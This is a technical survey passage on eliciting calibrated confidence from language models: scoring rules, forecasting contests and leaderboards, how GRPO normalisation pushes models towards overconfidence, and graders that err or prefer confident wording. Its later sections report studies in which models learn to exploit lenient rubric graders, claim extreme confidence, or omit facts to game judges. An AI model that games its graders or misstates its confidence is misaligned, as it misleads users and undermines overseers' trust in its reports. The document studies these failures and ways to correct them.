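Tan and colleagues point out that the reward is not proper. An answer that is right with probability $p$ earns $2p-1$ times its weight on average. If the other reports stay fixed, the agent therefore maximizes its expected reward by ranking the answer at the very top when $p$ is above one half and at the very bottom when $p$ is below. Absolute error encourages the same rounding.

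The reward also does not reliably favour an honest ranking. Suppose four answers have beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the ranks have weights of 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25 from top to bottom. The honest order earns 2.60 in total. Moving the 0.6 answer to the top lowers the total to 1.73 but raises that answer's own reward from 0.05 to 0.42. The training algorithm encourages this move because it credits each response with its own reward and ignores the loss it causes to the others.

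In practice the ranking improved anyway. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on modified HotpotQA questions and compared RLSR with RLCR, the correctness-plus-Brier reward.

| Training | AURC | ECE | Accuracy of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% |
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% |

RLSR ranked answers best but had nearly five times the calibration error of RLCR. On questions that all three trained models got right, the RLSR model's average confidence was 0.89, and on those that all three got wrong it was 0.52. The RLCR model's averages were 0.45 and 0.39, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much less.

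The model did not round its stated confidence as completely as feared. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions it had not trained on, it got more than half the answers right but stated 100% on only 3% of them. Perhaps training stopped before the incentive had its full effect, or the model couldn't tell well enough which answers were more likely right than wrong.

A hospital that uses a model's answers only above some confidence cutoff doesn't need calibrated confidence, because it can choose the cutoff on held-out questions. Luo and colleagues tried this on MedQA with a target of 75% accuracy. RLSR reached 78.9% on the test questions and RLCR reached 72.2%, but both models answered very few of the 1,273 questions. The percentages correspond to 30 right out of 38 for RLSR and 13 out of 18 for RLCR, so one more right answer would have put RLCR above the target too. RLSR's better AURC is much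 stronger evidence for the method than this test.

### Contests with a prize for first place

A proper score can also become improper when only the best score wins a prize. Suppose you and a rival both believe a single event has an 80% chance of happening, and your rival reports 80%. If you also report 80%, you tie and win half the time. If you report 81%, you score better whenever the event happens, so you win with probability 0.8. Adding that percentage point worsens your expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

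Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model two forecasters who care about both their own score and beating the other. In this model, a forecaster should typically exaggerate their stated probabilities towards 0 or 1. The paper also shows how someone who receives the forecasts can revise them to allow for the exaggeration.

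Real contestants do behave strategically. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the winner of a 2017 college basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a data-science platform. The winner had modelled rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that having many events doesn't generally make honesty the best strategy, although people often argue that it does. A forecaster who is far ahead can gain by hedging. Suppose you know that each of 20 independent events is 70% likely, while a rival knows nothing and states 50% throughout. Under the Brier score, you win if the share of events that happen is above the midpoint between your report and 50%. If you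 state 70%, more than 60% of the events have to happen, and you win 83% of the time. Stating 60% lowers that threshold to 55%, and you win 92% of the time.

With 100 events, the same hedge raises the chance from 98.3% to 99.9%, a smaller gain but still an incentive to state 60%. In a setting like this, Monroe and colleagues prove that it is never an equilibrium for everyone to be nearly honest, however many events there are. Weaker contestants have the opposite incentive, since a more extreme forecast makes their score more variable and improves their chance of winning by luck. But the paper also finds that two contestants will be approximately honest if each thinks it could win and is uncertain enough about the other's forecasts and the outcomes.

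A developer who tests many versions of a model and keeps the top scorer is running such a contest, even though no version plans to win. If the versions are about equally well informed and the test is short, the winner is more likely to be one that exaggerates its confidence.

### Contests that keep honesty best

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner deterministically can make honest reporting strictly better than every misreport. Such a contest has finitely many possible results but infinitely many possible reports, so some misreports must do as well as the honest one.

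Their solution is a lottery. With $n$ forecasters and a proper score $R$ between 0 and 1, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac1n+\frac1n\bigl(R_i-\text{average score of the others}\bigr).$$

The idea of comparing a score with the rivals' average comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004). Your report doesn't affect the others' scores, so you maximise your chance of winning by maximising your own expected score. In the 80% example, stating 81% now lowers your chance from 50% to 49.995%. Averaging these probabilities over several events keeps honest reporting optimal, even if the events are related.

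The drawback is that the winner is chosen almost at random. No entrant's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$, or 2% in a field of 100. A second mechanism holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the probability that it picks the most accurate forecaster approaches 1. But honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if contestants believe that information about one event doesn't help them predict the others. That condition would fail for ten questions about the same election.

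### How AI forecasting leaderboards score entries

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has used the *Brier Index* as its main score since March 2026. The index is 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, expressed as a percentage. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first described it as strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, then corrected this after readers objected. On a single question, the square root turns the squared error back into absolute error, so the best report is 0% or 100%.

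The distortion fades because ForecastBench takes the root only after averaging over all questions. For independent events that are each 70% likely, the best report is 100% with one or two questions and about 87% with three. With ten, Kučinskas and colleagues found it very close to 70%. ForecastBench uses hundreds, so the index itself gives little reason to misreport. Taking the root separately for each question would have turned the score back into absolute error.

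Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that ForecastBench scores these by subtracting the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due, which doesn't change the best report. Entrants see an earlier price, and Dominus calculates that submitting it unchanged would have scored 70.9 on market questions in August 2026, matching or beating 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries. Copying the price isn't necessarily misreporting, since the price is good evidence and an honest belief may be close to it, but a good score on these questions doesn't show that a model formed its own view.

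The forecasting platform Metaculus ranks models by comparing their logarithmic scores on the same questions. Subtracting a rival's score leaves honest reporting as the best strategy, for the reason Kilgour and Gerchak give. Metaculus also runs contests for forecasting bots and has announced $50,000 in prizes for a season of 300–500 questions and $1,000 for a two-week series of about 60 (Metaculus, 2026).

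The prizes bring back some of the incentive to exaggerate. Under the general rule in Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler Fairer Tournament Scores*, winnings are proportional to the square of a forecaster's summed score relative to the others. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so a riskier set of forecasts can earn more on average even if its average score is lower. Suppose the events are independent, a negative total wins nothing, and a bot believes each event is 70% likely while its rivals all state 60%. The bot maximizes its expected prize by stating about 77% in a contest with 60 questions, but about 71% in one with 400.

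Squaring is still milder than giving the winner the whole prize. Metaculus also considered making prizes grow exponentially with the total score, but noted in *New Tournament Scoring* that with many questions a single user would then take all the money.

A company may care more about its rank than about the prize. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed, and *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the top ten's scores were too close to tell apart. When scores are that close, an entrant who cares only about coming first has good reason to gamble on more extreme forecasts.

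## How the training algorithm can distort a proper reward

Many reasoning models learn through *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a 2024 algorithm that compares a model's responses to the same question with one another. The model learns from these comparisons rather than from the developer's original reward, and the two can favour different reports of uncertainty.

For each question, GRPO has three steps:

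1. The model produces a group of responses, often between 4 and 16, and a program scores each one.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward.
3. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The resulting number is the response's *advantage*. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

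Suppose the model's belief in an event is 0.7, the reward is the negated Brier score, and a group has just two responses, "70%" and "90%".

| Outcome | Reward for "70%" | Reward for "90%" | Advantage of "90%" before dividing | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70%) | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen (30%) | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
| Average | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.40 |

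On average, the updates make "90%" less common without the division, as they should, but more common with it. The Brier score discourages "90%" by making the rare loss four times as large as the frequent gain, but the division makes them equal. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two samples, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, so the size of the difference has no effect.

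Subtracting the mean does not cause the same harm here, because it scales the average update without changing its direction. With $G$ responses, the scale factor is $(G-1)/G$, since the mean includes each response's own reward.

### The tilted target

The same thing happens in larger groups. All the responses in a group forecast the same event, so they share its outcome, and the divisor depends on what that outcome was. Let $f(q)$ and $g(q)$ be the rewards for reporting $q$ if the event does or doesn't happen, $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ the average rewards in the two cases, and $\sigma_{\text{yes}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{no}}$ the standard deviations. In a large group, the average advantage of $q$ is about

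$$p\,\frac{f(q)-\mu_{\text{yes}}}{\sigma_{\text{yes}}} + (1-p)\,\frac{g(q)-\mu_{\text{no}}}{\sigma_{\text{no}}}.$$

The averages $\mu$ don't depend on $q$. What remains is the expected reward of an agent that weights the two outcomes by $p/\sigma_{\text{yes}}$ and $(1-p)/\sigma_{\text{no}}$ instead of $p$ and $1-p$. Rescaling those weights to add up to 1 gives the probability that training aims at:

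$$\tilde p = \frac{p/\sigma_{\text{yes}}}{p/\sigma_{\text{yes}} + (1-p)/\sigma_{\text{no}}}.$$

For example, suppose an agent believes an event has probability 0.7, and the reward spread is 0.1 if the event happens and 0.3 if it doesn't. The weights are 0.7/0.1 = 7 and 0.3/0.3 = 1, so the tilted target is 7/(7 + 1) = 0.875. The reward therefore elicits 0.875 instead of 0.7, even though the scoring rule is still proper.

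The spreads usually differ in just this way. If the model's reports cluster tightly around some value $q$, each spread is proportional to the slope of the reward there. Under Tan and colleagues' condition for a proper reward, those slopes have sizes $(1-q)H(q)$ and $q\,H(q)$, so the ratio of $\sigma_{\text{no}}$ to $\sigma_{\text{yes}}$ is $q/(1-q)$ for every smooth, strictly proper score. In terms of odds,

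$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If the agent's belief is 0.7 and its reports cluster at that honest value, the target is 0.84. Once the reports reach 0.84, the target rises to 0.93, and once they reach 0.93, it rises to 0.97. The target stays above the current reports for any belief above one half, and below them for any belief below one half. The report with the highest reward is therefore 0 or 1, as it is under absolute error, and switching from the Brier score to the logarithmic score doesn't help.

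### Overconfidence in experiments

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) first tested this on a synthetic task. They made 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, gave each category its own random rate of "yes" answers, and trained a minimal model to pick a probability from 1% to 99%. The reward was the logarithmic score. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether turning down one gene in a cell would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity, using laboratory results as the outcomes.

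They also tried two algorithms that don't divide. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other responses, and PPO subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward.

| Algorithm | ECE, synthetic | ECE, genes | Accuracy, synthetic | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
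| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

On the synthetic task, GRPO trained the model to report 99% for every category with a rate above one half and 1% for every other category. Its ECE was 0.239, close to the 0.25 that results from rounding evenly spread beliefs to 0% or 100%, as happens under absolute error. Accuracy didn't suffer, because it depends only on which side of one half a report falls, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

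Bereket and Leskovec also traced the feedback loop by computing advantages for a true probability of 0.7. When the reports were spread evenly over the range, the division did little harm because the two spreads were equal. When the reports clustered near 0.7, as happens once the model begins to settle on an answer, GRPO overestimated the advantage of more extreme reports, and the error grew with their extremity. They found the same pattern with the Brier score and suspected that it holds for strictly proper scores generally.

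The comparison on the gene task slightly disadvantages GRPO because it uses the training step at which the other three methods did best, well after GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall. Stopping GRPO earlier would presumably have reduced the model's overconfidence but not eliminated it.

Real forecasting questions gave a similar result. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a Brier reward on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the range, many at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. Extreme forecasts aren't necessarily wrong, but in one case the model described an event's probability as "almost zero" in its reasoning and then reported 0.000.

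### More than two outcomes

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. If outcome $k$ has probability $p_k$, and the rewards in a large group have standard deviation $\sigma_k$ when it occurs, the tilted target is proportional to $p_k/\sigma_k$. (Implementations add a tiny constant to each $\sigma_k$ to avoid dividing by zero.) The target matches the honest report, $p_k$, only if all the $\sigma_k$ are equal.

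With more outcomes, the tilt need not produce overconfidence:

| Outcome | Belief | Target with spreads 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | Target with spreads 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

They prove that the target is at least as sharp as the belief whenever more likely outcomes have smaller spreads. Otherwise the target can be flatter than the belief, or even rank a different outcome first, as in the last column. With two outcomes and tightly clustered reports, flattening can occur only while the reports are on the wrong side of one half.

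Their system, AlphaBet, trains GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter open model, to search a news archive and then state a probability for each outcome of a Polymarket question. To isolate the effect of the division, they trained the model with and without it under two proper scores and kept everything else fixed. The table gives the average Brier score on Brier's original scale.

| Reward in training | With the division | Without it |
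|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Training with the division made the model score worse than it had before training, when it scored 0.731 on the same test questions. Giving every outcome equal probability scored 0.771.

Unusable forecasts, rather than misreporting, account for about half of the gap in the first row. The model trained with the Brier reward and the division gave 121 unusable forecasts out of 3,188, compared with 3 without the division. Each unusable forecast received the worst possible score. In the second row, unusable forecasts were rare with and without the division.

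When Ye, Zhang and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid in both runs, the division still made both proper scores significantly worse, while the differences in accuracy were not significant. They split the Brier score into reliability, which measures calibration, and resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate what happens from what doesn't. The Brier score worsened mostly because reliability did, and the forecasts were too sharp. The formula doesn't strictly apply to this system, because it assumes that all responses in a group are based on the same evidence, and here each response is based on its own search.

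The formula also doesn't carry over directly to ordinary question answering, where a group can contain both right and wrong answers that share a single divisor. But when every answer in a group is right, the rewards vary little, so dividing by their spread amplifies the push towards higher confidence. Such groups are common on easy questions, so the division probably favours overclaiming there too.

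### Penalties that vanish

The division can also cancel the effect of the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose half the responses in a group are wrong and the other half abstain. If a wrong answer gets a reward of −1 and an abstention gets 0, their advantages after the division are −1 and +1. If the reward for a wrong answer is −9 instead, the advantages are the same.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* uses this to explain why Wu and colleagues' model, trained with a different stated threshold on each question, largely ignored the threshold. Only groups with all three results (right, wrong and abstaining) retain information about the size of the penalty, and these groups were rare and became rarer during training. If a model gives the same answer whenever it answers, no group contains all three. Training then favors answering over abstaining whenever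 the model's belief that its answer is right exceeds one half, whatever penalty the developer set.

Without the division, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did respond to the stated target. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Restoring the division made the abstention curves for different targets nearly coincide again. Even without the division, the model failed to distinguish the targets when the researchers multiplied all rewards by one minus the target throughout training to keep large penalties from dominating. They got both stable training and control over abstention by phasing that scaling in gradually.

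### What removing the division costs

Researchers who train models to state confidence often leave out the division, though sometimes for reasons other than keeping the reward proper. Damani and colleagues dropped it because doing so might help with extreme miscalibration, so their RLCR results are free of this distortion. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, dropped it to stabilise training when rewards vary little. But *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) still divides, so a paper's use of a proper reward doesn't guarantee that its model had an incentive to be honest.

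The division also helps by keeping updates to a similar size across questions. Without it, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues saw their model switch between English and Chinese and produce gibberish, so they added penalties for both. *GDPO* (2026) trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. With standard GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced the correct format 76% of the time. Without the division it never did, although its average accuracy was almost the same (29.3%, compared with 30.2% for standard GRPO). The paper's remedy is to normalise each reward separately, which would bring the tilt back for a confidence reward.

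*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that the division matters little when rewards are sparse and free of noise, but is harmful when they are noisy and close together. Forecasting rewards are noisy because an honest forecast of 70% gets a poor score by chance three times in ten.

Even without the division, different proper rewards can train different forecasters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B with five proper rewards on about 7,000 questions drawn from news events. Four reduced the ECE from 0.110 to between 0.043 and 0.057, but the fifth, Beta(8,8), reduced it only to 0.095. Its weight $H(q)$ is concentrated around one half and is less than a thousandth as large at 10%, so the model had almost no incentive to get its low forecasts right. Those forecasts mattered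 because fewer than three in ten of the events happened. Each reward had only one run in this comparison, so the small differences among the other four mean little.

### Rewards that depend on the group

Subtracting the group's mean reward is harmless only if each response's reward doesn't depend on the other responses. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) studies a reward similar to the one in *SanSi*: a point for a right answer, minus the share of the other responses that gave the same answer. Each response affects the other responses' rewards as well as its own, so it contributes to the group mean more than once. In a group of $G$ responses, subtracting that mean multiplies the penalty by $(G-2)/(G-1)$ relative to the point for a right answer.

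If the model has two options and believes the first is correct with probability 0.7, it should choose the first 70% of the time. The weakened penalty raises the share that maximizes reward to 73% in groups of eight and 80% in groups of four. The paper gives a corrected baseline that removes the bias for groups of three or more.

Dividing as well can have the opposite effect. For a reward that encourages varied answers, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculates that training in groups of four should settle on a probability of 0.875 for one of two answers without the division and 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division ended at 0.695.

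### Floors, rounding and format rewards

Developers often limit the logarithmic score so that it can't become infinite, and whether it stays proper depends on how they do this. Ye, Zhang and colleagues put a floor of 0.001 under the probability of whichever outcome occurred, and they show that this changes which report scores best. An agent that is 99.8% sure of an event but claims certainty loses no points if the event happens and 6.9 if it doesn't, which is slightly better on average than reporting 99.8%. The same holds for any belief above about 99.7%. The gain is at most about 0.001 points, but on a question with 20 unlikely outcomes at 0.2% each, the best report gives all of them zero probability, even though together they have a 4% chance.

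Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues instead clip the report itself to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring it. A claim of 100% then counts as 99.9% whether or not the event happens, so it no longer beats an honest 99.8%. This version stays proper, though not strictly, because reports of 99.9% and 100% earn the same. (The clipping in PPO and GRPO is something else, a limit on how far one update can change the model. It left calibration almost unchanged in Bereket and Leskovec's tests.)

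When an agent must choose its stated confidence from a fixed list, the value nearest its belief gets the best expected Brier score. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies the Brier score to a list of evenly spaced values, so with steps of 10%, a belief of 74% becomes "70%". The logarithmic score can favour a value further away. If the choices are 90% and 99%, "90%" gets the better expected score for beliefs up to 96%, even those closer to 99%. Models also round when they don't have to. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* found that an RLCR model gave only multiples of 10%, although its prompt allowed finer values. Rounding to the nearest 10% worsens the expected Brier score by at most 0.0025, so training does little to discourage it.

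Another common addition, a penalty for drifting from the original model, does move the best report towards the original model's report. If that model was overconfident, a strong penalty preserves some of its overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec used a very small penalty on the gene task and still got good calibration from the methods that don't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

A format reward doesn't change which report is best if it doesn't depend on the stated number and the model can put any number in the right format. It can still affect training. If one response in a group of 16 is malformed and loses a full point, that alone gives the group's rewards a standard deviation of 0.24. When the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, this added spread weakens the signal from confidence. The added spread also makes the standard deviations for the two outcomes more similar,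 which would reduce the tilted target in the earlier example from 0.875 to about 0.77.

The penalty for an unreadable answer must be large enough that the model doesn't score better by giving no forecast. An honest report's average Brier loss, $p(1-p)$, is never more than 0.25, so a penalty of 0.25 is just enough. With a penalty of 0.1, an unreadable answer would score better on average than an honest forecast for any belief between 11% and 89%. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues allow a wide margin by making an unreadable answer score no better than the worst possible forecast.

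Some format checks depend on the stated confidences. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* trains a model to give several answers with a confidence for each, and withholds the format reward if the confidences add up to more than 1. The rule applies only where at most one answer can be right, so honest confidences always pass. On a question with several right answers, honest confidences can add up to more than 1, and the same rule would then reward the model for understating them.

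## Graders that make mistakes or prefer confident wording

All the rewards described so far require the developer to know whether an answer is right. A program can check the answer to a sum, but the grader of a medical explanation can be wrong. That grader is usually a person, another language model or a *reward model*, which developers train to predict which of two responses people would prefer.

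With such a grader, a proper score elicits the probability of a favourable verdict. Let $e_0$ be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and $e_1$ the share of right answers that it rejects. An agent with belief $p$ then does best to report

$$p\,(1-e_1) + (1-p)\,e_0.$$

If the grader flips 10% of its verdicts at random, an agent with a belief of 0.95 does best to report 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

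| Belief | Random flips ($e_0=e_1=0.1$) | Lenient grader ($e_0=0.3$, $e_1=0.02$) | Strict grader ($e_0=0.02$, $e_1=0.3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

If a grader flips 10% of its verdicts at random, the agent learns to hedge, because its best report always lies between 10% and 90%. A lenient grader mainly raises the agent's reported confidence in answers that are probably wrong, while a strict one mainly lowers it for answers that are probably right. A developer who measured calibration with the same grader would not notice these errors, because the reports match the grader's verdicts.

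### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows the error rates, the reward can allow for them. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, start from any strictly proper score, with reward $f(q)$ for a right answer and $g(q)$ for a wrong one, and replace it with

$$\frac{(1-e_0)\,f(q)-e_1\,g(q)}{1-e_0-e_1}\ \text{ if accepted},\qquad \frac{(1-e_1)\,g(q)-e_0\,f(q)}{1-e_0-e_1}\ \text{ if rejected}.$$

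Averaged over the grader's mistakes, a right answer earns $f(q)$ and a wrong one earns $g(q)$, so the honest report is again the best. However, the correction makes the rewards noisier because it widens the gap between the rewards for acceptance and rejection by a factor of $1/(1-e_0-e_1)$. This factor is 1.25 when the grader misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and 5 when it misjudges 40% of each.

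Liu and Chen also show how to estimate the error rates without knowing any right answers, by measuring how often two or three people's reports on the same question agree. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes using this approach to score forecasts before the truth is known. The estimate assumes that, for any given true answer, one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Language models that share training data may well violate this assumption.

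### Mistakes that a model can exploit

Random grading errors don't change which answer the agent chooses, because an answer that is more likely to be right is still more likely to be accepted, but systematic errors can. For example, a model might have to choose between an answer that is 70% likely to be right, which the grader will judge correctly, and a persuasive answer that is 10% likely to be right but that the grader accepts 95% of the time. Under the RLCR reward (a point for a right answer minus the squared error of the stated confidence), the highest average reward for an answer is the square of its acceptance probability. That is 0.49 for the better answer and 0.90 for the persuasive one, which the model earns by stating 95% confidence.

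Liu and Chen's correction doesn't help here because it assumes every answer has the same error rates. If the developer corrected for average error rates of 10%, the best report for the persuasive answer would rise to 100%.

Models do find such mistakes during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. A language model graded each answer against a *rubric*, a weighted list of things the answer should contain. Three stronger models, not used in training, graded the same answers for comparison.

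The weaker of the two training graders, GPT-4o-mini, tended to be lenient from the start. On science answers, it wrongly credited 19.8% of all rubric items and wrongly rejected 4.4%. As training went on, the share of newly credited items that all three comparison models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

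The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising after the comparison models' scores had levelled off. Purely random errors at fixed rates would have made both level off together. A rising share could still partly mean that the model was running out of real improvements.

Many of the graders' errors were simple. They credited answers that met only part of a requirement, implied the required content without stating it, or addressed the right topic without making the required claim. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many errors, with nearly the same proportion of each type. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train the models to state confidence, so the experiment shows that models learn to exploit a grader, but not that they then claim certainty, which a proper confidence reward based on the same verdicts would favour.

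### Reward models that prefer confident wording

A grader can also give higher rewards for higher stated confidence, whether or not the answer is right. An agent then maximizes its reward by reporting 100% confidence, whatever it believes.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a preference for stated confidence in reward models of the time. The researchers took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test in which one response in each pair is better, and added a line to each response stating confidence from 0 to 10. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to a response with stated confidence of 7–10 than to the same response with 0–3, even when it was the worse of its pair. They also rated the worse response above the better one much more often when the worse one stated high confidence and the better one stated low confidence.

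They then trained Llama3-8B with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a reward model supplies the reward. The table gives the ECE when Llama3-8B answered without written reasoning.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA | Professional knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| RLHF, ordinary prompts | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
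| RLHF, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Same prompts, retrained reward model (PPO-M) | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Same prompts, adjusted reward (PPO-C) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Ordinary RLHF did not make calibration worse on these four sets. The clearest harm is in the third row, where the reward model scored responses that stated a confidence. In that run, the sum of accuracy and ECE is between 0.99 and 1.00 on every set, and confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A model that claimed 100% confidence in nearly every answer would produce these figures.

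For PPO-M, Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on the better response of a pair, and the reverse on the worse one. If a response has probability $c$ of being the better one, its reward for high confidence minus its reward for low confidence should ideally equal $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$ after this training. This difference is positive whenever $c$ is above one half, so the retrained model still gives high confidence the larger reward on any such response. The training examples contained only confidence scores of 0–3 and 7–10, so they did not train the model to reward middling scores more highly.

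PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, scores the rest of the response as $\hat r$, and gives the reward

$$\hat r + 2\,(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence and $\Delta$ is a running average of past scores. This is a straight line in $s$, so the best report is 1 for a response that scores above average and 0 for one that scores below. At $s=0$ the reward is always $\Delta$, whatever the response, so a model that expects to do badly has no incentive to improve its answer.

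Both changes are therefore improper, yet both lowered the ECE on all four sets and kept accuracy within three percentage points of ordinary RLHF. They did little to make the reported confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one between 49% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Perhaps the changes mostly offset the pull towards 100% without teaching the model which of its answers were more likely to be wrong.

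Newer reward models still prefer confident wording. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with the hedge. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

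Fein and colleagues want a reward model to rank answers in this order, from highest to lowest: direct and right, hedged and right, hedged and wrong, direct and wrong. Honest hedging requires this order, but when to hedge depends on the sizes of the reward gaps. If hedging lowers the reward for a right answer by $a$ and raises it for a wrong one by $b$, direct wording has the higher expected reward when the agent's belief that it is right exceeds $b/(a+b)$. With the biased models, $b$ was usually negative, so direct wording had the higher expected reward at any belief.

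To fix this, they find the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates hedged answers from direct ones, and remove it before the model computes the reward. Afterwards, the reward models scored direct wording higher when they identified the right answer and hedged wording higher when they didn't. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

A similar correction for stated confidence ("low", "medium" or "high") was harder to tune. It raised the correlation between the preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model, but at the same strength it cut another model's correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected rewards, so it is unclear how much less such a model would overclaim.

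Language models that act as judges have a similar bias against hedged answers, according to *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). People judging the same kind of answers were almost as accurate on hedged ones (87.0%) as on plain ones (87.3%). Replacing human graders with a model can therefore introduce a penalty for hedging.

### Graders that favour caution

Some graders instead discourage uncertain claims, especially in long answers. If a judge deducts points for each false claim and gives none for true ones, any claim the model isn't certain of lowers its expected reward. The model therefore scores best by leaving such claims out.

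*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes early training runs that rewarded only factual support. Within a few steps, an 8-billion-parameter model's responses became much shorter, and the researchers had to add a penalty for answers too short to judge. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that models avoided false claims by giving less information.

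A model may learn to leave out facts even when the judge is told to value completeness. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to write detailed image captions, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. The judge gave each caption one overall score and was told to reward coverage and penalise needless hedging. The captions still became much shorter, with fewer false claims but more missing facts. On a separate test of counting objects, the model's score fell from 44.1 to 31.1 when the judge had no reference caption to compare with.

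The judge may have overlooked omissions. On the same set of captions, it found 0.80 missing facts per caption when given a human-written reference and 0.44 without one. A penalty for omissions has little effect if the judge misses nearly half of them.

The same paper has the most direct evidence on hedging words. In another version, the judge listed individual errors instead of giving an overall score, and phrases such as "possibly" and "might be" incurred a separate penalty. Without that penalty, the rate of such phrases rose from 0.89 to 1.75 per hundred words, even though the judge was already instructed to count needless hedging as an error. The rates of false claims and missing facts hardly changed.

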